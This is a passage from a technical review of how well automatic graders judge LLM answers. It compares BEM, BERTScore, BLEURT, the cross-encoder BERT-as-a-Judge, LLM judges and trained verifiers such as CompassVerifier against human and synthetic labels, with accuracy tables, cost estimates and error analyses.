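| EMDR² (looks up answers) | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR (looks up answers) | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |

BEM's ranking of the 12 systems was much closer to the human ranking than exact match's was, with a Kendall correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.23. GPT-4's correlation was 0.79. But BEM misranked the LLMs. InstructGPT prompted with examples came first in the human ranking but tied for ninth in BEM's, behind the version that received only the question.

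Kamalloo and colleagues blame grading errors on invented details in long answers. People marked 86 of the question-only version's answers wrong, and 47 of these contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. BEM accepted 18 of the 47 as correct, InstructGPT accepted 30, and GPT-4 accepted 9.

These counts limit how accurate BEM can have been. It accepted 191 of this version's 301 answers. At least 18 of those 191 were wrong, so it accepted at most 173 of the 215 correct answers. Its sensitivity was therefore at most 80% and its specificity at most 79%. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so BEM's acceptance rate of 63.5% was closer to the human rate of 71.4% than it would otherwise have been.

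Length can't be the whole explanation, however. BEM undercounted correct answers by 16 percentage points for the version with examples, twice the undercount for the question-only version, although the examples probably led to shorter answers. Part of the shortfall comes from incomplete reference lists, since people judged whether an answer was true. Across all the systems, BEM rejected 217 correct answers, about a third of which were for questions with many possible answers. For example, one question asks for a government monopoly in the United States, and the reference list doesn't include "The United States Postal Service", which is correct.

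Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that nothing could replace human evaluation at the time. The second study, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, reached a similar conclusion with a much larger set of answers. Its dataset, EVOUNA, covers 3,020 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), the source of NQ-open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Five systems answered every question, for a total of 24,790 answers. The annotators judged only the direct answer, so a false detail in the explanation after it didn't count against a system.

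The next table shows each grader's accuracy on the NQ answers, in percent. The string rule accepts an LLM's answer if it contains a reference answer. The column "accept everything" shows the share of answers that people marked correct.

| Answers from | Average tokens | Accept everything | String rule | BERTScore | BLEURT | GPT-3.5 as judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (looks up answers) | 4.8 | 68.9 | 89.7 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
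| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 74.1 | 84.1 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 73.0 | 80.3 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 39.9 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 49.7 | 79.9 | 82.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 | 69.5 | 95.5 |

(The paper prints two conflicting sets of human figures. The shares above are the ones that fit its precision and recall results.)

For people, the long answers were almost as easy to grade as the short ones, but they were harder for the automatic graders. On the last three systems, BERTScore did worse than accepting every answer would have. BLEURT, a cross-encoder, looks steadier, but its lead over accepting every answer shrinks from 15.5 points on FiD's answers to 2.9 on Bing Chat's. The string rule did well because only 1.1% of its verdicts accepted a wrong answer, compared with 14.8% of BERTScore's.

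The GPT-3.5 judge shows the clearest effect of length. Its accuracy was 90% on answers of up to 35 tokens, 71% on those of 36 to 70, and 40% on those above 175. Length may not be the only cause, because Bing Chat wrote the longest answers and also formatted them unusually. The judge's accuracy on Bing Chat's answers also depended on the prompt. It rose from 69.5% to 80.4% when the judge had to reason before its verdict, but fell to 55.6% when the judge gave its verdict first and the reason afterwards.

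BERTScore still has this problem. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which tested LLMs on two sets of Greek exams, reports that BERTScore gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer. On one of the exams, BERTScore gave a small Llama model 66%, while an LLM judge gave it 31%.

BEM was trained only on short extracts, and neither of the 2023 studies tested a cross-encoder trained on long answers. The studies therefore couldn't show whether cross-encoders in general fail on LLM answers or only the ones that existed then.

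### A cross-encoder trained on LLM answers

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built BERT-as-a-Judge to fill this gap. They collected answers from 36 open-weight LLMs of 11 families, with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks of three kinds:

- Six sets of multiple-choice questions, from school science (ARC) to graduate-level science (GPQA).
- Four sets of questions about a passage (SQuAD, HotpotQA, CoQA and DROP), which the paper calls context extraction.
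- Five sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises (GSM8K) to AIME, an American competition exam.

The LLMs could reason before answering and were prompted to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. Nemotron-Super-v1.5, an LLM from Nvidia, was then given the question and the reference answer and instructed to label each response correct or incorrect based only on its final answer. The cross-encoder is therefore trained on synthetic labels, with Nemotron as its teacher model.

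The cross-encoder started from the smallest version of EuroBERT, which has 210 million parameters. Training consisted of one pass through about a million labelled examples and took about 20 hours of GPU time. The examples came from seven of the benchmarks, so the other eight could be used to test it on unfamiliar questions. A tenth of the examples was enough for multiple choice and mathematics, but accuracy on passage questions kept improving with more examples.

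### How pattern matching changes the rankings

The usual way to grade long LLM answers is pattern matching, in which a program searches for the phrase "Final answer:" and compares what follows with the reference. For the comparison, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used exact match for multiple-choice questions, the word-overlap score ROUGE-L for passage questions, and a formula checker for mathematics.

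This can go wrong at either step. The program may not find the phrase. For example, 92% of Llama-3 70B's answers on the MATH benchmark ended without a final answer that the program could read. Pattern matching agreed with the labels on only 27% of this model's MATH answers, while the cross-encoder agreed on 94.5%. In mathematics overall, pattern matching lowered Llama-3 70B's rank among the 36 models by about 13 places.

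The comparison can also fail after the program has found the phrase. In one case the reference was "45", but the LLM had written 45 inside the formatting code for a box, so the two didn't match. Qwen-3 32B followed the required format on nearly every multiple-choice question but still lost 24 percentage points and about 18 places. Gemma-3 4B rose about six places because other models' scores fell, while its own changed by only 0.3 points.

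Most errors on passage questions happen at the comparison step. Using the cross-encoder only when the program can't find a final answer therefore raised accuracy on these questions just slightly, from 73.0% to 75.2%. Giving every answer to the cross-encoder raised it to 89.2%.

### Comparison with LLM judges

The table shows how often each grader agreed with Nemotron's labels, in percent. The LLM judges' figures are averages over the benchmarks of each kind, and these judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

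| Grader | Parameters | Multiple choice | Passage questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | – | 88.8 | 73.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen-3, ready-made | 0.6 billion | 55.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-3, trained on the same labels | 0.6 billion | 92.6 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| Gemma-3, ready-made | 12 billion | 97.4 | 88.3 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-3, ready-made | 14 billion | 98.0 | 84.5 | 94.9 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 0.21 billion | 97.7 | 89.2 | 93.9 |

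BERT-as-a-Judge is as accurate as the two large judges on multiple choice, slightly less accurate on mathematics and more accurate on passage questions. It takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. Letting the LLM judges reason before grading didn't make them more accurate, and neither did using models much larger than 10 billion parameters.

Training made much more difference than architecture. The small Qwen-3 model improved by 37 points on multiple choice when it was trained on the same labels as the cross-encoder, with the same amount of computation. The cross-encoder was still better, by 5.1 points on multiple choice, 2.5 on mathematics and 0.4 on passage questions.

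The lead over Gemma-3 on passage questions comes entirely from the benchmarks that supplied training examples:

| Benchmark | In the training data? | BERT-as-a-Judge | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Yes | 89.3 | 81.1 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 90.8 | 89.6 |
| CoQA | No | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| DROP | No | 88.2 | 92.5 |

The cross-encoder will therefore probably do somewhat worse than a good 12-billion-parameter judge on new passage questions. The large gap on SQuAD may also be due to the labels, because a grader scores higher on that test if it has learned how Nemotron grades borderline answers.

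The cross-encoder did well on the other unfamiliar benchmarks, scoring 98.6% on TruthfulQA, 96.4% on MMLU-Pro and 95.1% on ASDiv. But these had the same format as benchmarks in its training data, so they test new subject matter more than a new kind of task. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tested it on unfamiliar LLMs by leaving certain models' answers out of the training data. Accuracy on those models' answers usually changed by less than a percentage point. One of the larger drops, from 87.4% to 84.4%, was on a small model's answers to questions about a passage.

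Removing the question from the input lowered accuracy by five points on passage questions, but only 0.4 points on multiple choice. The version without the question was still 11 points more accurate than pattern matching on passage questions. This version can also grade answers to questions about pictures, since it needs only the two answers as text.

The format of the answers matters too. A second version of the model was trained on answers that LLMs wrote without formatting instructions. It scored 91.6% on such free-form answers to passage questions, compared with 84.3% for the original, but 85.8% on formatted answers, compared with 89.2%. The developers recommend the second version on their download page, artefactory's *BERTJudge*, so users who follow that advice won't get exactly the accuracy in the main table. The page's sample code scores several answers to a question about the capital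 of France. One answer gives both Paris and London as possibilities before ending on London, so a rule that accepts any answer containing "Paris" would wrongly accept it.

### Answers without a clear ending

BERT-as-a-Judge has one serious weakness that the averages don't show. On the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025, it scored 89.8% and 92.5%, but most LLMs failed these exams, so a grader that rejected every answer would have scored 80.2% and 85.6%. BERT-as-a-Judge did worst on four of the more capable models, OLMo-3 32B and the three sizes of Ministral-3. It agreed with the labels on only 64% of their 240 AIME answers.

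These four models left out a readable final answer on at least 80% of the AIME questions. The limit of 2,048 tokens per reply is a more likely cause of the errors than the missing answers alone, because Llama-3 70B left out a readable final answer every time and the cross-encoder still scored 93.3% on its answers. Models that reason at length would often have run out of space before reaching a conclusion, leaving both the teacher and the cross-encoder without a clear final answer to judge. This explanation also fits OLMo-3 32B on GPQA, where about half of its answers had no readable ending and the cross-encoder's accuracy was 77.7%, the lowest for any of the 36 models.

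Each AIME exam has only 30 questions, and picking out the worst four models exaggerates the problem somewhat. But the pattern appears on both exams. Before using a cross-encoder, an evaluator should check for incomplete replies and count or rerun them.

### Why BLEURT appeared to fail

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tested BLEURT, which scored very low. They write that it failed to generalize across the tasks, but the cause is simpler. The table compares the accuracy of their smaller BLEURT model with the share of answers that Nemotron labelled wrong.

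| Benchmark | Answers labelled wrong | BLEURT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| ASDiv | 18.5% | 18.4% |
| CoQA | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| GSM8K | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| SQuAD | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.6% | 85.3% |

The two columns match to within 0.3 points on all 15 benchmarks. A grader that rejected every answer would score the same, so BLEURT must have rejected nearly every answer at the threshold of 0.5. It learned to rate one sentence against another, so it presumably gives a low score to a page of reasoning when the reference is a single letter or number.

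On EVOUNA, BLEURT made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it accepted about nine in ten of Bing Chat's answers, including most of the wrong ones. BLEURT can therefore accept or reject almost everything, depending on the texts and the threshold. Balamurali and Cheng used a later version, BLEURT-20, and applied a standardized conversion to its scores before comparing them with people's yes-or-no labels.

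JudgeLM, a family of LLMs trained to score answers from 1 to 10, had a similar problem. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues counted scores above 5 as "correct", the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26.7% on GSM8K, almost exactly the share of wrong answers. These results don't show how well BLEURT or JudgeLM would grade with a suitable threshold, so beating them at these settings is little evidence of how well BERT-as-a-Judge grades. Pattern matching and the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 judges are the meaningful comparisons.

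### Checking the labels against people

All the accuracy figures for BERT-as-a-Judge measure agreement with labels from another LLM, Nemotron. To compare those labels with human judgment, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had 11 annotators label a random sample of the answers. Their 3,212 annotations matched Nemotron's 97.5% of the time, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Agreement ranged from 96.3% on TruthfulQA to 99.4% on AIME 2025.

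The remaining 2.5% amounts to 80 cases. In a third of them, the answer was ambiguous and either verdict was reasonable. Another 22% were long answers with several valid intermediate results, which led Nemotron to err. Plain misreadings by people accounted for 19%, and those by Nemotron for 17%. The last 9% depended on fine differences in meaning.

The paper then estimates how accurate the cross-encoder would be against human labels. Let $A_S$ be its accuracy against the synthetic labels, $A_H$ its unknown accuracy against human labels, and $\rho$ the rate at which the two kinds of label agree. Every label is either "correct" or "incorrect", so the cross-encoder can agree with a person in two ways:

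1. The person agrees with Nemotron, and the cross-encoder does too.
2. The person disagrees with Nemotron, and so does the cross-encoder.

If the cross-encoder agrees with Nemotron equally often whether or not the person does, the probabilities multiply:

$$A_H = A_S\,\rho + (1 - A_S)(1 - \rho) = (2\rho - 1)A_S + 1 - \rho$$

With $\rho = 0.975$, the accuracy of 89.2% on passage questions becomes

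$$A_H = 0.95 \times 0.892 + 0.025 \approx 0.872$$

The same formula turns 97.7% into 95.3% for multiple choice and 93.9% into 91.7% for mathematics.

There is reason to doubt the assumption of independence, because the cross-encoder learned from Nemotron and may have picked up its mistakes. To test how much this matters, let $c$ be the share of the disputed cases, those where Nemotron and the person disagree, in which the cross-encoder sides with Nemotron. Without any assumption of independence,

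$$A_H = A_S + (1 - \rho)(1 - 2c)$$

Independence means $c = A_S$, which is 0.892 for passage questions. The paper's formula therefore already assumes that the cross-encoder repeats Nemotron's verdict in 89% of the disputed cases. If it repeated the verdict in every disputed case, $c$ would be 1 and the accuracy would be $0.892 - 0.025 = 86.7\%$, only half a percentage point lower than the paper's estimate.

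The value of $\rho$ matters about as much. On passage questions, people agreed with Nemotron in about 96.8% of cases, slightly less often than average. Using this figure lowers the estimate to 86.7% under independence and to 86.0% if the cross-encoder copies every disputed label. The main result still holds despite the label errors, since pattern matching would reach only about 72% after the same correction.

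They do matter for the close comparison with Gemma-3, which was not trained on Nemotron's labels and may share fewer of their errors. Suppose Gemma-3 matches Nemotron's labels in 70% of the disputed cases and the cross-encoder matches them in all of those cases. At $\rho = 0.975$, Gemma-3 would be 87.3% accurate against human labels and the cross-encoder 86.7%, which reverses their order on passage questions.

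Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues write that their observations are consistent with independence, but they give no figures to support this. Only the 80 disputed cases are relevant, and they are too few to estimate $c$ precisely. Running the cross-encoder on the 3,212 answers and comparing its verdicts with the human ones would be a more direct check. It would also let them report sensitivity and specificity, which the paper's accuracy figures don't separate.

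### Which long answers it can grade

The replies in this study are long, but the grader only has to find a letter, a number, a formula or a phrase from a passage and compare it with the reference. Grading an explanation or an essay is a different task, because each sentence can be right or wrong and the answer can't be reduced to one line. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues limit their claims to questions with objectively verifiable answers and leave summaries, translations and computer code to future work. The study also doesn't test the grading of invented details, which worried Kamalloo and colleagues, because the labelling instructions were to ignore everything except the final answer.

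The main results are for English. In a smaller test on English and translated versions of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the English-trained cross-encoder scored at least 95.8% in each of 12 languages. Brief extra training on 20,000 multilingual examples raised every score. But the cross-encoder needs little knowledge of Hindi or Vietnamese to recognize that an LLM chose option B, so these results are weak evidence of how well it grades free-text answers in other languages.

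The human check has a related limit. The 11 annotators came from the Artefact Research Center, where two of the researchers work, and the paper doesn't describe them as experts in the subjects tested. Grading most of the answers didn't require expertise. The graduate-level science questions were all multiple choice, so an annotator could compare the chosen letter with the reference without understanding the science. But judging whether a physician's free-text diagnosis means the same as the reference would require medical knowledge, and the 97.5% agreement doesn't show that either Nemotron or the annotators could do that.

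## When does an LLM judge grade better than a cross-encoder?

An LLM judge grades better when the verdict depends on something that a cross-encoder's training labels didn't cover, such as a marking scheme, a unit conversion or a fact about the world. Its rules come from a written prompt, so an evaluator can change them in minutes, but changing the prompt or the model can also make the grades unintentionally stricter or more lenient. The flexibility of a prompt adds little when the task is only to compare a final answer with a reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that their small cross-encoder roughly matched Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 judges on this task.

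### What a judge can do with written instructions

An LLM judge can apply a marking scheme it wasn't trained on. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses GPT-5.4-mini this way. The model receives the task, a reference solution and the candidate solution, and scores ten aspects of the answer, including whether the result and the legal basis are right and how well the answer applies the law to the facts. The scores add up to a total out of 100, which the benchmark converts to the German scale of 0 to 18. A cross-encoder would first have to be trained on answers graded on all ten aspects.

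A judge can also grade new types of question without retraining. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in LLMs, gave its judge separate rules for questions with one right answer, questions with several, and ambiguous questions. For the ambiguous ones, the judge had to decide whether the reply committed to a specific answer, which doesn't involve matching a reference. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.0%, 99.3% and 100% of the replies to the three types. There was only one annotator, so these figures can't be compared with agreement between humans.

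A third advantage of LLM judges, at least in principle, is that they can work through units and algebra. A judge can write out a conversion from kilometers to meters before it gives a verdict, while a cross-encoder has to recognize the match from patterns in its training data. But there is little evidence that written reasoning helps. It didn't make judges more accurate in tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, perhaps because most of the answers in those tests were easy to compare.

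Knowledge of the world helps a judge catch false details, and GPT-4 caught more of them than BEM in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. Li and colleagues found that the two kinds of grader make different mistakes on short answers. Their RoBERTa cross-encoder tended to accept related words with different meanings, such as "king" for "queen" or "left" for "right". GPT-4 was more likely to overlook missing detail. For example, it accepted "2018" for "March 25, 2018" although the question asked when something happened.

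### What 10,000 verdicts cost

In 2024, Li and colleagues measured how much time and money several graders needed to grade 10,000 answers. Their grader, PEDANTS, is a simple classifier that uses word statistics, the type of question and the quiz rules described earlier. Prometheus 2 is an open LLM trained to evaluate text.

| Grader | Time | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 3 seconds | none |
| PEDANTS | 1 minute | none |
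| RoBERTa cross-encoder | 5 minutes | none |
| GPT-4 | 140 minutes | $120 |
| Prometheus 2 | 19 hours | none |

The cross-encoder and Prometheus 2 ran on a graphics processor, whose cost the table leaves out.

GPT-4 grading cost $120 but agreed with people only slightly more than PEDANTS and the cross-encoder did. Agreement for these three graders was fairly steady across eight datasets, while for exact match, token F1 and BERTScore it varied between about 25% and 90%. The cross-encoder's advantage over PEDANTS was on longer answers. Prometheus 2 was the slowest grader and made simple mistakes, such as rejecting "No." when the reference was "No". GPT-4 was more clearly worth its price for ranking LLMs, where it and PEDANTS reproduced the human order more reliably than the other graders did.

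Prices have fallen sharply since then. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, reports that grading with Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.00411 per question, or about $41 for 10,000. This judge agreed with people on 96.6% of 150 answers (kappa 0.93). The benchmark uses Qwen3.6-Plus instead, which agreed with people about as well and cost much less.

*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares six inexpensive judges with manual labels. The last column below is an estimate that assumes 500 input tokens per answer and excludes the judge's output, which costs extra, especially if the judge reasons at length.

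| Judge | Kappa with manual labels | Price per million input tokens | Input cost for 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.92 | $0.17 | $0.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.74 | $0.15 | $0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | $0.30 | $1.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.68 | $0.07 | $0.35 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.67 | $0.28 | $1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Price is a poor guide to quality among these judges. The best one costs less than two of the others, and Llama 3.3 70B is 35 cents cheaper than the best but grades far worse.

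For a single benchmark of this size, the fee is no longer a good reason to avoid an LLM judge, but it still matters when the number of answers is very large. A million answers would cost about $85 in input with Qwen 3.6 Plus and over $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.7 at the *DocScope* rate. BERT-as-a-Judge has no fee and grades 10,000 answers on a laptop in just over half an hour.

Evaluators can also save money by calling the judge only when they need it. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a paper on training LLMs, first checks answers to search questions by exact match and sends only those that fail to the judge. This recovers correct answers with unusual wording, but the judge can only turn rejections into acceptances, so its mistakes can only raise the score.

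### How the prompt and the model change the grades

The most thorough test of judge designs is *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), which combined ten reasoning models, three prompts of different length and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 judges. Each judge saw the reference answers and graded the same 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%, and lower reasoning effort made no difference to accuracy.

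That accuracy figure is somewhat inflated, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the true label wherever at least 90% of the judges agreed. They labeled only the other 47 answers by hand. All 60 judges agreed on 429 answers, so those grades count as correct by definition. The average judge's 21 or so errors all fall among the remaining 171 answers, where its accuracy was about 88%.

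The judge's design had a much larger effect on the kind of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong answers it accepted. The most detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. With 21 errors in 600 answers, the prompt change would lower the measured benchmark score by about 2 points, and the model change could move it by almost 4. Two research groups could therefore report noticeably different scores for the same answers even if their judges were equally accurate.

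Li and colleagues point out that companies periodically update their commercial LLMs, which can change the grades. Anyone can keep a copy of a cross-encoder, and it will give the same score to the same input years later. An evaluator can get the same stability from an LLM by downloading an open-weight model and keeping the prompt unchanged, but then has to supply the hardware.

### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

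An LLM judge's own knowledge can also interfere with grading against a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing the reference answers with false ones. They used questions from four datasets, including NQ-Open and SciQ, a set of school science questions. In the *random swap*, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name. In the *plausible swap*, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer.

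For every question, GPT-4o then wrote one sentence that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the false one. The judges had instructions to grade against the reference they were given. A judge that followed them would accept only the sentence that matched that reference, even if the reference was false. Half of the sentence-reference pairs matched, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 13 judges, in percent, before and after random swaps.

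| Judge | NQ-Open, original | NQ-Open, swapped | SciQ, original | SciQ, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 97.6 | 64.2 | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 98.5 | 69.7 | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B, reasoning version | 98.7 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

GPT-4o's main error was rejecting answers that repeated the false reference. It did this in 73% of such cases on NQ-Open and 86% on SciQ, compared with 29% on NQ-Open and about 40% on SciQ for plausible swaps. In one example, the question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference and candidate answers were both "Bing Russell". GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong, that the answer should be Shere Khan, and that the candidate was therefore incorrect.

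Two further tests suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused the loss of accuracy. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own answer, the loss almost disappeared. The loss was also larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing facts, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs.

They then tried four remedies on GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on NQ-Open when the references were false.

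| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| Explicit instruction to use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 40.3 | 8.1 |
| Majority vote over several rounds of reasoning | 42.7 | 7.1 |

The explicit instruction helped most with absurd references, but GPT-4o still lost over 20 points. Reasoning helped with plausible references but hurt with random ones, because it let the model recall the true answer.

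Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem affects even strong judges and persists in larger models. Their results for GPT-5 are more encouraging, because it lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary models of the same size, so an evaluator can avoid most of the problem by choosing the right model.

How much this fault matters depends on the references. Overriding a mistyped reference could even make the grade fairer. But an evaluator may use false or surprising references on purpose, for example to test whether an LLM follows a fictional passage, or may have references that are newer than the judge's training data. A judge that overrides these references is no longer grading against them, and the evaluator can't tell this from the verdict.

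All 13 judges were generative LLMs, so we can only infer whether a small encoder shares the fault. A similarity model such as SAS doesn't take the question as input, so it can't detect that "Bing Russell" is a false answer to it. A trained answer grader does take the question as input, but it is trained to compare the answers and should usually accept a sentence that contains the whole reference. A small model can still have the fault, since a Qwen-3 judge with only 4 billion parameters lost 24 points on NQ-Open. A cross-encoder trained on an LLM's labels might also learn to override some references as that LLM does, although such overrides should be rare in training data with mostly correct references. Running the swapped pairs through BEM and BERT-as-a-Judge would be an easy way to find out whether they share the fault.

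### LLMs trained to check answers

Some graders are generative LLMs that, like cross-encoders, have been trained on graded answers. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents three such models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and a test set called VerifierBench.

VerifierBench is deliberately difficult. Liu and colleagues started with over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 LLMs and discarded those that three smaller judges agreed on. They had DeepSeek-V3 grade the rest with several prompts, and people labelled about 5,000 of the responses still in dispute. The final set has 2,817 responses, of which 39% are correct, 54% are wrong and 7% are invalid, for example because the text breaks off or the question is faulty. A grader that rejected everything would score about 61%.

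The annotators also explained their verdicts, and Liu and colleagues turned the explanations into more than 30 patterns. For example, an answer in different units is correct if the values agree after conversion. A formula equal to the reference is correct unless the question asks for the simplest form. An interval that wrongly includes an endpoint is incorrect. The training data for CompassVerifier include examples built from these patterns, as well as equivalent versions of complicated formulas.

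The next table gives accuracy in percent. The average covers four subject areas, and the other columns show three of the seven answer types. xVerify is an earlier family of trained checkers.

| Grader | Average | Multiple choice | Formulas | Several sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 80.0 | 67.2 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1 | 89.4 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 79.8 | 95.7 | 60.8 | 66.9 |
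| CompassVerifier, 3 billion | 85.0 | 95.7 | 68.8 | 80.8 |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | 90.8 | 96.2 | 79.9 | 93.6 |

Even a very small trained model is enough for multiple choice, which fits the results for BERT-as-a-Judge. Model size matters more for formulas and answers with several parts. Accuracy makes the general judges look better on formulas than they were, because most of the formulas were wrong and a judge gets credit for rejecting those. The paper's accuracy and F1 scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted only 16 correct formulas, while the largest CompassVerifier accepted 86.

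However, the general judges had to answer without reasoning first, so these results don't show how well they handle algebra when they can write out the steps. General judges have also improved, and GPT-5.4-Mini later scored 90.8% on the same benchmark with an ordinary prompt, the same as the largest CompassVerifier.

Training a model to check answers can make it worse at following unfamiliar prompts. When Liu and colleagues gave several graders a new prompt from another benchmark, the xVerify models could no longer follow the instructions. CompassVerifier was trained on many differently worded prompts, and the accuracy of its largest version fell only from 89.7% to 86.8%.

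### Comparison rules as editable code

In a trained checker, as in a cross-encoder, the grading rules are hidden in the model's parameters, so an evaluator can't simply correct the rule if the model wrongly rejects "6.79" for "6.79 Nm". In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) keep the LLM judge unchanged and write the rules down outside it.

Their system builds its rules as follows:

1. The current grader marks 5,000 answers with known labels.
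2. An LLM groups the recurring errors and drafts a "rule card" for each group. The card states when a rule applies, how to compare the answers, and when to leave the decision to the judge.
3. If the comparison is mechanical, the LLM turns the card into program code. Otherwise it adds advice to the judge's prompt.
4. The system accepts new code only if it handles its own examples and similar counterexamples properly and causes no new errors on the 5,000 answers.

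The rule for "6.79 Nm" accepts the number without its unit only if the question asks for newton meters and the response has a single final value. Another rule preserves capital letters in scientific names, because software that ignored them would treat two different corn genotypes, "AaCCRr" and "AaCCrr", as the same.

During grading, the code runs first, and GPT-5.4-Mini judges only the answers that no rule covers. Zhao and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks with 8,295 answers in total:

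| Grader | Average accuracy | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|
| Largest CompassVerifier | 89.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, the benchmarks' own prompts | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, AutoVerifier's prompt | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, AutoVerifier's prompt and code | 93.1% | 93.1% |

The code decided 32% of the answers without a call to the judge, and none of these 2,665 verdicts contradicted the benchmark's label. The 1.8-point gain from adding code is the most informative result, because the model and the prompt stayed the same. The method beat the best rival on each benchmark by only 0.1 to 0.5 points, although the paper claims a large lead over other verifiers. There may be little room left for improvement. When Zhao and colleagues inspected 80 of the remaining disagreements, they traced 53 to doubtful labels or ambiguous answers.

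### Choosing between them

The choice between an LLM judge and a cross-encoder depends partly on how many answers there are to grade. To train a cross-encoder for a new kind of question, an evaluator usually needs an LLM or a group of people to label many thousands of examples. BERT-as-a-Judge needed at least 100,000. Someone with 10,000 answers to grade is better off having the LLM grade them directly, unless a suitable cross-encoder already exists.

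A cross-encoder is better when answers resemble its training data, end in a short final answer, and need grading in large numbers or over several years. It also suits confidential answers that can't leave the evaluator's computers, and it is probably safer when references deliberately contradict common knowledge.

An LLM judge is better than a cross-encoder for marking schemes with several criteria, for rules that may still change, and for answers whose correctness depends on knowledge the reference doesn't contain. Before relying on the scores, the evaluator should record the exact model and prompt, and compare the judge's grades with human grades to see how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

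For mathematics and science with many formulas, units or multi-part answers, a trained checker such as CompassVerifier is worth its extra size, especially when its grades are used to train another model, because the grader then runs constantly. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by rewarding answers that a grader accepted. Its score on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 2.7% to 8.9% with a rule-based formula checker as the grader, and to 21.2% with the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 judge that wasn't trained for grading raised it to 19.8%, so most of the gain over the rule-based checker came from using a model instead of rules. If the same formatting or unit errors recur, a few tested lines of code in front of any of these graders will fix them with less compute than a larger model.

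## How do automatic graders compare with specialists in medicine, science and university exams?

In specialist fields, LLM judges usually agree moderately or strongly with experts, while BERTScore and word-overlap scores agree weakly or not at all. Very few studies, if any, seem to have tested a cross-encoder on LLM answers graded by specialists. In the closest study, *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error*, Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to grade university exams, but students, not LLMs, wrote the answers.

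Some benchmarks use a cross-encoder on LLM output. *NoRA* (2026), which tests reasoning about how to act in first-person scenes, uses one to compare each action, fact and reason a model gives with a reference. Its developers tried two bi-encoders and two cross-encoders, and chose a cross-encoder trained, like SAS, on the STS benchmark because its scores came closest to GPT-5.4's. Their test therefore measures agreement with an LLM judge, not with experts.

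### Why specialist answers are harder to grade

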